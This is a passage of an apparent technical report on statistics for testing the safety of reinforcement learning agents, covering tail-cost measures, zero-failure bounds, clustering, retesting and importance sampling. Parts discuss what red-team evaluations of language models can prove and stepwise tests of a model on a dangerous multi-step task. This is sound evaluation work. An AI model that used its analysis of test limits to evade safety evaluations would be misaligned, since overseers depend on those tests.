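Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing returns by their interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores when all tasks and training runs are pooled. Two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on one Atari game, which raised their means a lot but was little evidence of how well they played the other games. The interquartile mean is almost unaffected by such a score. Detecting an improvement also takes fewer training runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

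The interquartile mean discards the highest quarter of values, which for cost contains the events a safety test is meant to detect. In the example with 90 episodes at zero and 10 at 100, the interquartile mean over episodes is zero, and it would still be zero if the ten episodes had a cost of a million each. A-Lag's violation rate is below 25% in all five environments, so the interquartile mean over episodes of its excess cost would be zero in all of them. The same is true of Safe AD in every environment except Ant.

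*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the interquartile mean for both cost and reward, over eight tasks and several training runs. Each score is the result of a whole run, so the summary does not discard single bad episodes. But if a method has its highest costs on the same two of the eight tasks in every run, those costs make up the top quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean drops, so their size does not affect the summary.

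Agarwal and colleagues propose another measure, the optimality gap, which suits safety much better. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with a shortfall of zero for any score above the target. Excess cost is the same idea with the direction reversed. Both measures ignore how far a result beats the target, but they count every shortfall or excess in full, however extreme.

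They also recommend performance profiles, which give the share of runs that score above each threshold. For episode costs with a fixed budget, the curve's height at the budget is the violation rate, and the area under the curve beyond the budget is the excess cost.

Extremes can also disappear from plots. OmniSafe, the software library that GS and colleagues used to train their agents, shows the distribution of episode costs during training for several algorithms. Its documentation discusses "extremes", defined as the maximum constraint violation, but the plots omit all data points beyond three standard deviations, so readers can't see the maximum.

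The rule can remove more than a few freak results. If a share p of episodes has the same high cost and the rest have none, the high cost lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. This is more than 3 whenever p is below 10%, no matter how large the cost is. With 91 episodes at zero and 9 at 100, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is about 29, so the rule would delete all nine bad episodes and the agent would look perfectly safe in the plot. If a few huge values make a plot hard to read, a logarithmic axis or a note with the number of omitted points would fix this without hiding them.

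### Averaging only the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of the results, where the tester chooses α. To compute it over episodes with α = 0.1, a tester averages the highest tenth of episode costs. The cost at the boundary of that tenth is the value at risk. Tetteh and Fleming's figure of 139 for the worst tenth of episodes, from an agent with a mean cost of 19, is a CVaR.

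Authors define α in two ways. Eckel and colleagues use it for the share of outcomes in the tail, as this report does. In *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023), α is a confidence level, and α = 0 gives the ordinary average. "CVaR at 0.1" could therefore mean the average over the worst tenth of outcomes or over the worst nine tenths.

A tester can also average over the worst tasks. This requires averaging the cost within each task first and then taking the highest tenth of the task averages. Suppose an agent runs for ten episodes in each of ten mazes, and ten of the 100 episodes cost 100 while the others cost nothing. The results depend on where the costly episodes occur:

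| Costly episodes | Mean cost | CVaR over episodes | CVaR over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each maze | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Five in each of two mazes | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| All ten in one maze | 10 | 100 | 100 |

CVaR over episodes measures how bad the worst episodes are, and CVaR over tasks shows whether they are concentrated in a few tasks. When the number of tasks isn't a multiple of ten, the last task included in the worst tenth gets a partial weight. With 32 tasks, for example, the three worst tasks count fully and the fourth worst gets a weight of one fifth.

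*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) trained agents that adapt to new tasks to maximise CVaR over tasks, which is the average return on the worst tasks. Earlier work in the field had mostly optimised the average over all tasks. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) reports CVaR for a simulated robot that has to reach 80 randomly drawn goals. The standard method, MAML, had an average return of −21.1 overall and −29.2 on the worst half of the tasks. A method designed to help with hard tasks had averages of −19.2 and −28.4. These figures imply that the average on the better half rose by 3.0, from −13.0 to −10.0. The gain on the worst half was only 0.8, which is less than the uncertainty given for MAML's own result (±1.37). A reader who saw only the overall averages might assume that the hard tasks had benefited most.

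CVaR uses few data, because the worst tenth of 30 mazes is only three mazes. Chance also makes the worst mazes look worse than they are. In the earlier example, chance within a deployment had a variance of 7. With that variance, if all 30 mazes were equally hard and the agent ran 15 times in each, the three highest maze averages would exceed the true mean by about 1.1 collisions. Both problems get worse when CVaR covers a smaller fraction of the mazes. One deployment per maze is often the most efficient way to estimate a mean, but a reliable CVaR over tasks needs many deployments in each maze. *Theoretical Investigations* leaves out worst-case returns because they fluctuate too much.

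### Estimating the tail beyond the data

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the probability of costs larger than any in the test. For many distributions, the amounts by which results exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(G_c − u > x | G_c > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale of the overshoots and ξ the weight of the tail. A larger ξ makes very large costs more likely, ξ = 0 gives an exponential decline, and a negative ξ implies an upper limit.

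Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this distribution during training. They fit it to the costs above the current average, and require a high quantile of the cost, instead of the mean, to stay within budget. They found that the normal distribution used to approximate costs in earlier work fits the tail poorly. In the example where 10 episodes in 100 have a cost of 100, a normal distribution with the same mean of 10 and standard deviation of 30 would put only 0.13% of episodes at 100 or more, instead of 10%.

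The method could also help to summarise a test. Suppose 5% of episodes exceed a budget of 25, and the fit gives β = 10 and ξ = 0.2. The estimated share of episodes with a cost above 75 is then 0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 50/10)⁻⁵, or 0.16%. This estimate is very sensitive to ξ, however, and would be 0.03% for ξ = 0 and 0.41% for ξ = 0.5. With 1,000 episodes, and therefore 50 violations, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.17, so the data could hardly rule out either value.

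The theory assumes that results are independent and come from one distribution, but episodes from the same few mazes don't meet that assumption. It also describes costs far out in the tail, and the average cost that Gao and colleagues use as a threshold may not be far enough out. The method adds little in a short grid-world episode, because an agent can't have more than 30 collisions in 30 steps.

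### Return and cost together

None of these cost measures penalises an agent for doing nothing. GS and colleagues' definition of failure does, because it covers missed goals as well as episodes over budget. Their unified reliability metric is the share of episodes without a failure. They accept an agent if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. On the PointGoal task, with a budget of 100 and 10,000 episodes per agent, they found these failure rates:

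| Agent | Fails the task | Over budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

Only TRPO-Lagrangian passes the combined test of task performance and safety. PPO and TRPO would pass if the test covered only task performance, and PPO-Lagrangian would pass if it covered only safety.

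The combined measure is most useful when an agent breaks down. With 5% observation noise, PPO went over budget less often on the car task (14.6% of episodes instead of 19.5%), but its combined failure rate rose to 74.5% because it now failed the task in 70% of episodes. A single episode can fail in both ways, so testers can't calculate the combined rate from the separate rates and have to count the episodes that fail in at least one way.

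How well this works depends on the definition of the goal. If an episode counted as successful whenever it ran to its time limit, an agent that stood still would get a perfect score.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses a related measure, the safe goal count, which includes only goals reached within the cost budget. An idle agent scores zero. Unlike the failure rate, the count increases with speed, so a faster agent can score higher than a safer one. For example, an agent that reaches ten goals per episode and exceeds its budget in 30% of episodes averages seven safe goals per episode, while an agent that reaches six goals and never exceeds its budget averages six. The paper also reports the ordinary goal count, which would be ten and six here, so readers can see that the faster agent reached some goals unsafely.

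Any single score fixes the relative weight of success and safety, and users may not agree with that weighting. PPO-Lagrangian's combined failure rate on PointGoal is more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's, but almost all of the difference comes from missed goals. A user who can send the robot out again after a missed goal would consider the two about equally good. The combined measure also treats a cost of 101 like a cost of 1,000. A weighted sum of return and cost accounts for the size of the cost, but it gives credit for reducing costs that were already within budget. Ray and colleagues object that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which lower costs no longer make the system meaningfully safer.

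Ray and colleagues suggest a ranking that doesn't need an exchange rate between return and cost. Every agent that satisfies the constraint ranks above every agent that doesn't. Among those that satisfy it, one agent dominates another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. This leaves many pairs unranked, which seems right when the choice depends on the user. But with a budget of 25, an agent with an excellent return and a mean cost of 25.1 would rank below one that never moves, so the rule needs some allowance for measurement error.

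Whether one agent beats another on both return and cost depends on how cost is measured. Kwon and colleagues note that A-Lag does not have both a lower violation rate and a higher final return than Safe AD in any environment. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag has a higher return (218.5 compared with 206.7) but also a higher violation rate. If we use excess cost instead of violation rate, A-Lag is better on both return and cost in HalfCheetah. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either a trade-off or a clear win, so developers should choose it before the test.

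## What can be concluded when few or no violations are seen?

Suppose an agent has a cost of 100 in one episode out of 1,000, on average, and no cost in the others, so its true mean cost is 0.1. If a tester runs 500 independent episodes, the probability of seeing no bad episode is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In that case all 500 costs are zero, so their standard deviation and standard error are also zero. The tester would then report a mean cost of 0 ± 0, which looks like an exact measurement of a perfectly safe agent.

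There is a 30% chance of seeing exactly one bad episode, which would give a result of 0.2 ± 0.2. An interval of two standard errors either side of that result contains the true mean, but the interval from 0 to 0, which results from seeing no bad episodes, doesn't. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only about 39% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the same failure in tests of language models, where a model that answers every question correctly gets an error bar of zero.

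The standard 95% interval can still be unreliable when a test shows a violation or two. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. With n trials, the interval for a single violation ends at about 2.96/n. At n = 592 this drops just below 0.5%, so the interval from every test with exactly one violation misses the true rate.

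### The zero-failure bound

A clean test does contain information, because a high violation rate would probably have produced a violation. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can rule out any p for which this probability is below some small α, such as 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = α and solving for p gives the upper bound

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 500 clean episodes and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.60%. The true rate of 0.1% in the example is well within it.

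For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is about e^(−np), so the bound is about −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is close to 3/n (the rule of three). The numerator is 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

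Solving for n instead gives the number of clean episodes needed to show that the rate is below a given limit:

| Limit on the violation rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) presents a software tool that uses these numbers to decide how many times to repeat a test of a program that behaves randomly. In one example, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake. The tool runs the agent up to 299 times to check that it falls into a hole in at most 1% of episodes, and up to 2,995 times to check that it takes too long in at most 0.1% of episodes, stopping at the first failure. One trained agent took too long in about 0.2% of episodes, and the tool caught this in 99 of 100 repetitions of the test.

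Checking a limit takes far fewer episodes than estimating the rate. Estimating a rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs by the standard formula that Christensen and colleagues give, although they report over 70,000. That is about six times the 2,995 needed to check the limit.

A bound on the violation rate also bounds the mean cost if the cost of an episode has a known maximum. If all 500 episodes have zero cost and the maximum is 100, the upper bound on the mean is 0.60% × 100 = 0.6. The report could give the result as "0, with an upper bound of 0.6" instead of "0 ± 0". Without a maximum, the test can't bound the mean, because it could miss a one-in-a-million episode with an arbitrarily high cost.

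*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when probabilities are combined. Suppose a tester checks for ten different hazards in ten separate tests of 500 episodes and sees no violations. The rule gives a bound of 0.6% for each hazard, and adding the ten bounds gives 6%. But if the ten rates added up to 6%, the probability of seeing no violations in any of the tests would be about e^(−30). Calculating the bound jointly gives 0.6% for the sum, the same as for a single hazard.

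### When a few violations occur

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to k violations in n episodes. It is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would have probability α:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summed over j from 0 to k,

where X is the number of violations and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. For k = 0 this reduces to the zero-failure bound. In practice, software finds p as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

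GS and colleagues calculated how many episodes are needed to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5%:

| Failures | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

An agent with a true violation rate of exactly 5% has at most a 10% chance of passing any one of these tests. The larger tests are useful because good agents are more likely to pass them. An agent with a true rate of 2% passes the 45-episode test only 40% of the time, but passes the 132-episode test 73% of the time.

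GS and colleagues trained one agent with the TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm to run as a four-legged robot, and it never exceeded its budget in 10,000 test episodes. They report an upper bound of 0.04% on the probability that it does so. The zero-failure bound at 90% confidence would be 0.023%, but they test nine noise settings and divide the permitted error by nine so that all the bounds hold at once. The bound applies only to the conditions in the test. When they perturbed the agent's observations adversarially by up to 6%, it exceeded its budget in 48 of 10,000 episodes (0.48%), about ten times the bound for normal conditions.

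### Wilson, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals

Several other methods avoid the zero error bar. The Wilson interval still uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of the observed rate. With no violations, its upper end is z²/(n + z²), where z is the usual normal multiplier.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each violation rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, k violations in n episodes lead to a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. This is the Clopper–Pearson distribution with one extra clean episode. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1.

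For 500 independent episodes, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are:

| Method | No violations | Three violations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0% | 1.17% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 1.20% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.38% | 1.40% |
| Wilson | 0.54% | 1.49% |
| Uniform prior | 0.60% | 1.54% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.60% | 1.54% |

Statisticians disagree about which interval to use. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. Both groups aim for intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains it at least 95% of the time whatever the true rate is, so it is wider than necessary for most rates. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and for the larger samples needed to offset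 it.

For safety claims, the Clopper–Pearson interval's guaranteed coverage seems worth its extra width. In the main simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so we can learn little from their average coverage about rates near 0.1%. Brown and colleagues also warn that one-sided intervals behave differently from two-sided ones. For example, the one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound is about 2.7/n after a test with no violations, but an agent with that violation rate would produce such a test 6.7% of the time, so the real confidence is about 93%. Most software computes two-sided intervals by default. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 3.7/n after a test with no violations, because it corresponds to a one-sided bound at 97.5%.

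The bootstrap is useless when there are no violations and unreliable when there are only a few. With one violation in 500 episodes, its upper bound is 0.6%, compared with 0.95% for Clopper–Pearson. The two bounds nearly agree once there are 20 violations.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) proposes a simple repair, adding one or two artificial successes and as many artificial failures before resampling. After 500 clean episodes, adding one of each gives an upper bound of 3/502, almost the same as the 3/500 from the rule of three. The repair is most useful for quantities with no exact formula, since Clopper–Pearson is just as easy for a plain violation rate.

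### 9,000 clean episodes in 30 mazes

All these bounds assume independent trials. Suppose a tester runs an agent for 300 episodes in each of 30 mazes and sees no violations. If we treat the 9,000 episodes as independent, the 95% bound is 0.03%. If we instead treat each maze as one trial, which fails if any of its 300 episodes has a violation, there are 30 clean trials and the bound is 9.5%.

The bound of 0.03% applies to the average violation rate in these 30 mazes. It holds even if the mazes have different rates, provided that episodes within a maze are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that learns from one episode to the next. The bound of 9.5% applies to the share of new mazes from the same generator that would show a violation in a 300-episode test.

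If 9% of the generator's mazes are bad and the agent exceeds its budget in one out of ten episodes there, the average violation rate over all mazes is 0.9%, which is 27 times the smaller bound. Yet the probability that a sample of 30 mazes contains no bad maze is 0.91³⁰, or 6%. Running 3,000 episodes in each maze instead of 300 would hardly change this probability.

A clustered standard error doesn't help here, because it is zero too. Another option is to divide the 9,000 episodes by the design effect to get an effective sample size. Anglin found in simulations that intervals for nested data need both this adjustment and a correction to the degrees of freedom. With an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size is 99 episodes and the bound on the average rate over all mazes is 3.0%.

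Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects to putting an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the violation rates of different tasks follow a beta distribution. For the 30 mazes, this model gives a bound of 0.3% if ρ is 0.1, 0.8% if ρ is 0.3 and 1.6% if ρ is 0.5.

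The bound also depends on how violation rates are distributed across mazes. If a few mazes have a violation rate of about a third and the others have none, ρ can again be 0.3, but the bound is about 3% instead of 0.8%. The tester cannot choose among these assumptions from a clean test, because ρ cannot be estimated when all the results are the same. The tester could apply a stricter budget to the same episodes, so that some violations appear, and see how strongly they cluster. Otherwise the safe figure is 9.5%, the average rate if 9.5% of mazes had a violation in every episode and the others had none.

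Testing more mazes is a better solution. With 30 episodes in each of 300 mazes, the total is still 9,000 episodes, but the bound for new mazes is 1.0%. However, this bound now refers to a 30-episode test.

Published results can leave it unclear whether violations should be counted per prompt or per response. According to Kaur, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a refusal. The 95% interval for the proportion of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its responses was harmful, there could have been between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

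### Can clean tests certify very low rates?

Even at a violation rate of 0.001%, an agent that runs for a million episodes would have about ten violations. Kaur argues that when harms are rare enough, finding none in a test of any realistic size is almost worthless as evidence of safety. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a language model, but the argument applies to any series of independent trials.

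Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the agent has an elevated violation rate p, or it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. A clean test multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

Λ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

If a tester runs 520 trials, the size of a well-known set of harmful prompts, and sees no violations, Λ is 0.77 for violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A tester who began with even odds would lower the probability of the 0.1% rate only from 50% to 44%.

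If the tester wants Λ to be at most some threshold τ, the test needs about −ln(τ)/(p(1 − r)) trials. Suppose nobody can afford more than N trials. Then no clean test can reach the threshold when p is below

−ln(τ)/(N(1 − r)).

For N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this limit is 0.0014%, below which even the largest feasible test can't halve the odds.

By the same formula, clean tests are stronger evidence when the rates being compared are higher. With p = 1%, 520 clean trials divide the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by almost 14. Even one violation in 520 trials would support the lower rate, because the expected number is 5.2 at 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%.

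The mathematics is simple and correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. The most important is the limit on the number of trials, which varies a lot. A team could run ten million episodes in a grid world, which would lower the limit on the violation rate to 0.000014%. With its 200 hours, the robot team from the earlier example could run 1,200 deployments in a single layout, for a limit of 0.12%, or 92 deployments with a new layout each time, for a limit of 1.5%. Clustering among trials would raise the limit.

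Kaur also assumes that the definition of a violation is fixed and that the trials are a passive sample. A stricter definition that counts near misses raises p and may bring it above the limit. A directed search for failures can be more informative than random trials if it makes an unsafe agent much more likely to fail than a safe one.

### Prior evidence and severity

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that testers usually know something before the test and should put it into the prior, especially because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 500 episodes without a violation, a uniform prior implies a 50% probability that the next 500 will also have none, while the Jeffreys prior implies 71%. The article adds that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and it recommends being candid rather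 than conservative.

Prior knowledge also affects what we can conclude from a pass. Even if all runs pass, it doesn't follow that the property holds with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error, although Christensen and colleagues write that it does. Suppose 99% of the agents that developers submit have a violation rate just above 1%, and the others never have violations. The 299-run test would pass about 5% of the bad agents and all the good ones, so 83% of the agents that pass would be bad.

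Prior evidence can greatly lower a bound, but the test may then contribute little. If earlier evidence is equivalent to about 2,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.15% before the test and 0.12% after 500 more clean episodes. The safety claim then depends almost entirely on whether the earlier evidence applies to this agent. Results from a previous training run may not apply, since training runs can differ considerably.

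Another reply is that the evidence required should depend on the harm. Kaur derives the threshold τ from a decision rule. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe agent divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the agent is unsafe. Deployment is worthwhile if the odds after the test are at most 1/L, so τ = 1/(LO). With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this requires:

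| Cost ratio L | Prior odds O | Threshold τ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,386 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 9,204 |
| 100 | 1/20 | 0.2 | about 3,200 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1 | 0 |

Severity weighting therefore helps with mild violations, such as a robot brushing against a wall, for which a modest test may be enough. It makes Kaur's problem harder for catastrophic violations, because L is large and the harm is usually also rare. The last row shows that no test is needed if the prior is favourable enough, so whoever chooses the prior may in effect make the decision.

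### Testing intermediate steps

Some disasters require several things to go wrong one after another. A warehouse robot might hit a person only if its camera doesn't detect the person, its planner then chooses a path through that spot, and its emergency brake fails. Testers can set up each of these situations directly instead of waiting for the whole sequence.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examine what such tests can show about an AI agent that attempts a dangerous task in several steps. They reanalyse published results for two of Google's early Gemini models on a four-step task. Testers started the model at the beginning of each step, in a prepared state, and let it try that step ten times. It failed every time, which is the desired result for safety.

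If each of the four steps is tried ten times without success, and their success probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the probability of this result is ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄))¹⁰. At 97.5% confidence, we can rule out any combination of p₁ to p₄ that makes this probability less than 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four are equal, at 8.8% each. The probability of passing all four steps in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or 0.006%. Establishing the same bound with complete attempts would take about 61,000 attempts without a success, compared with 40 short trials.

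The conclusions that the record supports about repeated attempts depend on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts at single steps the agent could make before its probability of completing the task might exceed 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, they can certify 169 attempts with a simple formula and 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can certify only 10.

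The saving comes from multiplying small probabilities, which requires strong assumptions. The agent must not be able to skip a step or find another route, and its chance of success at each step must be no higher than in the prepared test, whatever happened at earlier steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this last condition the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. A common cause of failure at several steps would violate it. If darkness disabled the robot's camera, planner and brake together, the probability of an accident would be the probability of darkness, not the product of three small probabilities. In the four-step example, a common cause with a probability of 8.8% would make the true risk nearly 1,500 times the calculated one.

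Step-by-step tests can therefore get past Kaur's limit, but only by replacing a very large number of trials with knowledge of how failures happen. They are most convincing when engineers have designed the steps to be independent, for example with a brake that has its own sensor and power supply.

### Stopping early and testing again

The bounds also assume that the tester fixed the number of episodes and the rule for passing in advance. The tester can still stop at the first violation and reject the agent, as ProbTest does, because stopping then never turns a fail into a pass. But the bounds may not hold if the tester can keep running episodes until the result is good.

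GS and colleagues suggest that testers save effort by extending a test only while certification still looks feasible. A tester might take this to mean running 45 episodes and accepting the agent if there are no failures, otherwise continuing to 77 and accepting it with one failure, and so on up to 132 episodes with three. Each test alone would pass an agent with a true failure rate of 5% at most 10% of the time. But the agent now has four chances, and its total probability of passing is

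9.9% + 4.6% + 3.1% + 2.3% = 19.9%.

The real confidence is therefore 80%, not 90%. If the tester continued indefinitely in this way, the agent would eventually pass.

If a test is planned for 59 episodes and none has a violation, it shows with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. The same streak does not show this if testers kept running episodes until it appeared, because an agent with a violation rate of 5% will eventually produce 59 clean episodes in a row, after about 390 episodes on average. A report that mentions only the streak would therefore be very misleading, even though it is true.

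Retesting after a failure is harder to avoid, because developers will try to fix the problem and then test again. Suppose the fixes don't work and the violation rate stays at 5%. The agent then has a 4.9% chance of passing each new 59-episode test, and a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Retesting in the same mazes would be even worse, since the developers may have fixed only the violations they saw there.

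Developers can correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the tests in advance. For a total error of 5%, they could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later one. The first test would then need 72 clean episodes instead of 59 to show a violation rate below 5%, and the second would need 86, in new mazes. The probability of ever passing an agent whose rate is 5% or more stays below 5%, however many tests follow. The tester can divide the error in the same way among several planned checkpoints within one test. With four checkpoints and a total error of 10%, each gets 2.5%, so the first would require 72 clean episodes instead of 45.

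## How can a test find violations that random trials miss?

More random trials after a clean test will lower the upper bound on the violation rate, but they are an expensive way to find out what the rate is or how violations happen. If the true rate is p, the estimate from N independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error,

√((1 − p)/(pN)).

For small p, the relative error is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of violations. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 violations, however rare they are. That means about 10,000 trials if the violation rate is 1%, and about a million if it is 1 in 10,000. *A survey of rare event simulation methods for static input–output models* (Morio, Balesdent and colleagues, 2014) also gives the figure of a million.

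Testers have three main ways to see more violations for the same effort. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common, and splitting restarts the agent from near misses. Both still estimate the violation rate. Directed search uses any method to find failures, and produces examples but no estimate of the rate.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of task x in normal use. The method has four steps:

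1. Choose a sampling distribution Q that produces dangerous tasks more often than P does.
2. Draw N tasks from Q and run the agent once in each.
3. Give each violation the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). Runs without a violation count as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by N.

A task that Q produces ten times too often gets a weight of one tenth, so the estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every task in which a violation is possible.

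Suppose obstacles crowd the starting cell in 1% of mazes. The agent violates its budget in 10% of runs in these mazes and never in the others, so the true rate is 0.1%. A test on 1,000 random mazes would find one violation on average, with a relative error of 100%. If the tester makes half of the mazes crowded instead, each violation there has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. About 50 of the 500 crowded runs will have violations, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%. The relative error falls to 14%, a level that would require about 53,000 random mazes with plain sampling.

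### A falsely small standard error

Now suppose that another 1% of mazes contain a dead end, where the agent violates its budget in 20% of runs. The true violation rate is then 0.3%. The tester doesn't know about dead ends and makes 99% of the test mazes crowded. A violation in a crowded maze has a weight of about 0.01, and a violation anywhere else has a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99.

Only about ten of the 1,000 test mazes are not crowded, and there is a 98% chance that none of them produces a violation. The tester then reports a rate of about 0.10% with a standard error of 0.01%, although the true rate is 0.3%, about 20 standard errors higher. In the other 2% of tests, a single violation with a weight of 99 raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimates average 0.3% across tests, but hardly any single estimate is close to that.

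No weight in this example exceeds 99, so the variance is finite. But Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* that finite variance alone does not make the method stable with a fixed number of samples.

A common way to limit the weights is to draw only a share α of the tasks from the dangerous distribution and the rest from P. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use such a mixture because it keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, no weight exceeds 2, and a test of 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of at least one violation in a dead end, up from 2%.

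Dietrich and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the violation rate that holds with confidence 1 − β:

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

Z̄ and V are the mean and variance of the N weighted results, and W is the largest possible weight. The last term allows for violations that the test happened to miss, and it can be large. In the example without dead ends, 1,000 episodes from the half-and-half mixture would give a standard error of 0.014% but a 95% bound of 1.9%. Plain sampling with one violation in 1,000 episodes gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.47%. Importance sampling can therefore make an estimate more precise while giving a weaker guarantee than plain sampling. In this example, its bound becomes as tight as plain sampling's only when both use around 100,000 episodes.

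### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

To choose Q, the tester has to know which tasks are dangerous, and an agent that rarely fails gives little information about this. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got this information from earlier versions of the same agent. They tested a simulated humanoid that has to stay on its feet and a simulated car that has to avoid walls. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes at the end of training, but it had fallen much more often earlier in training.

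Uesato and colleagues trained a network on these earlier records to predict the failure probability f(x) from the starting condition x and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling with Q(x) proportional to P(x)√f(x). The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) over all x, and this Q minimizes that sum if the predictions are right.

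| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the numbers of episodes after which 95% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate. The predictor made the search hundreds or thousands of times faster, but estimation only about 15 to 34 times faster. A search can stop at the first failure, while a good estimate has to cover every important kind of failure.

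The predictor also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests couldn't rank the 36. The agent chosen using the weighted tests was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

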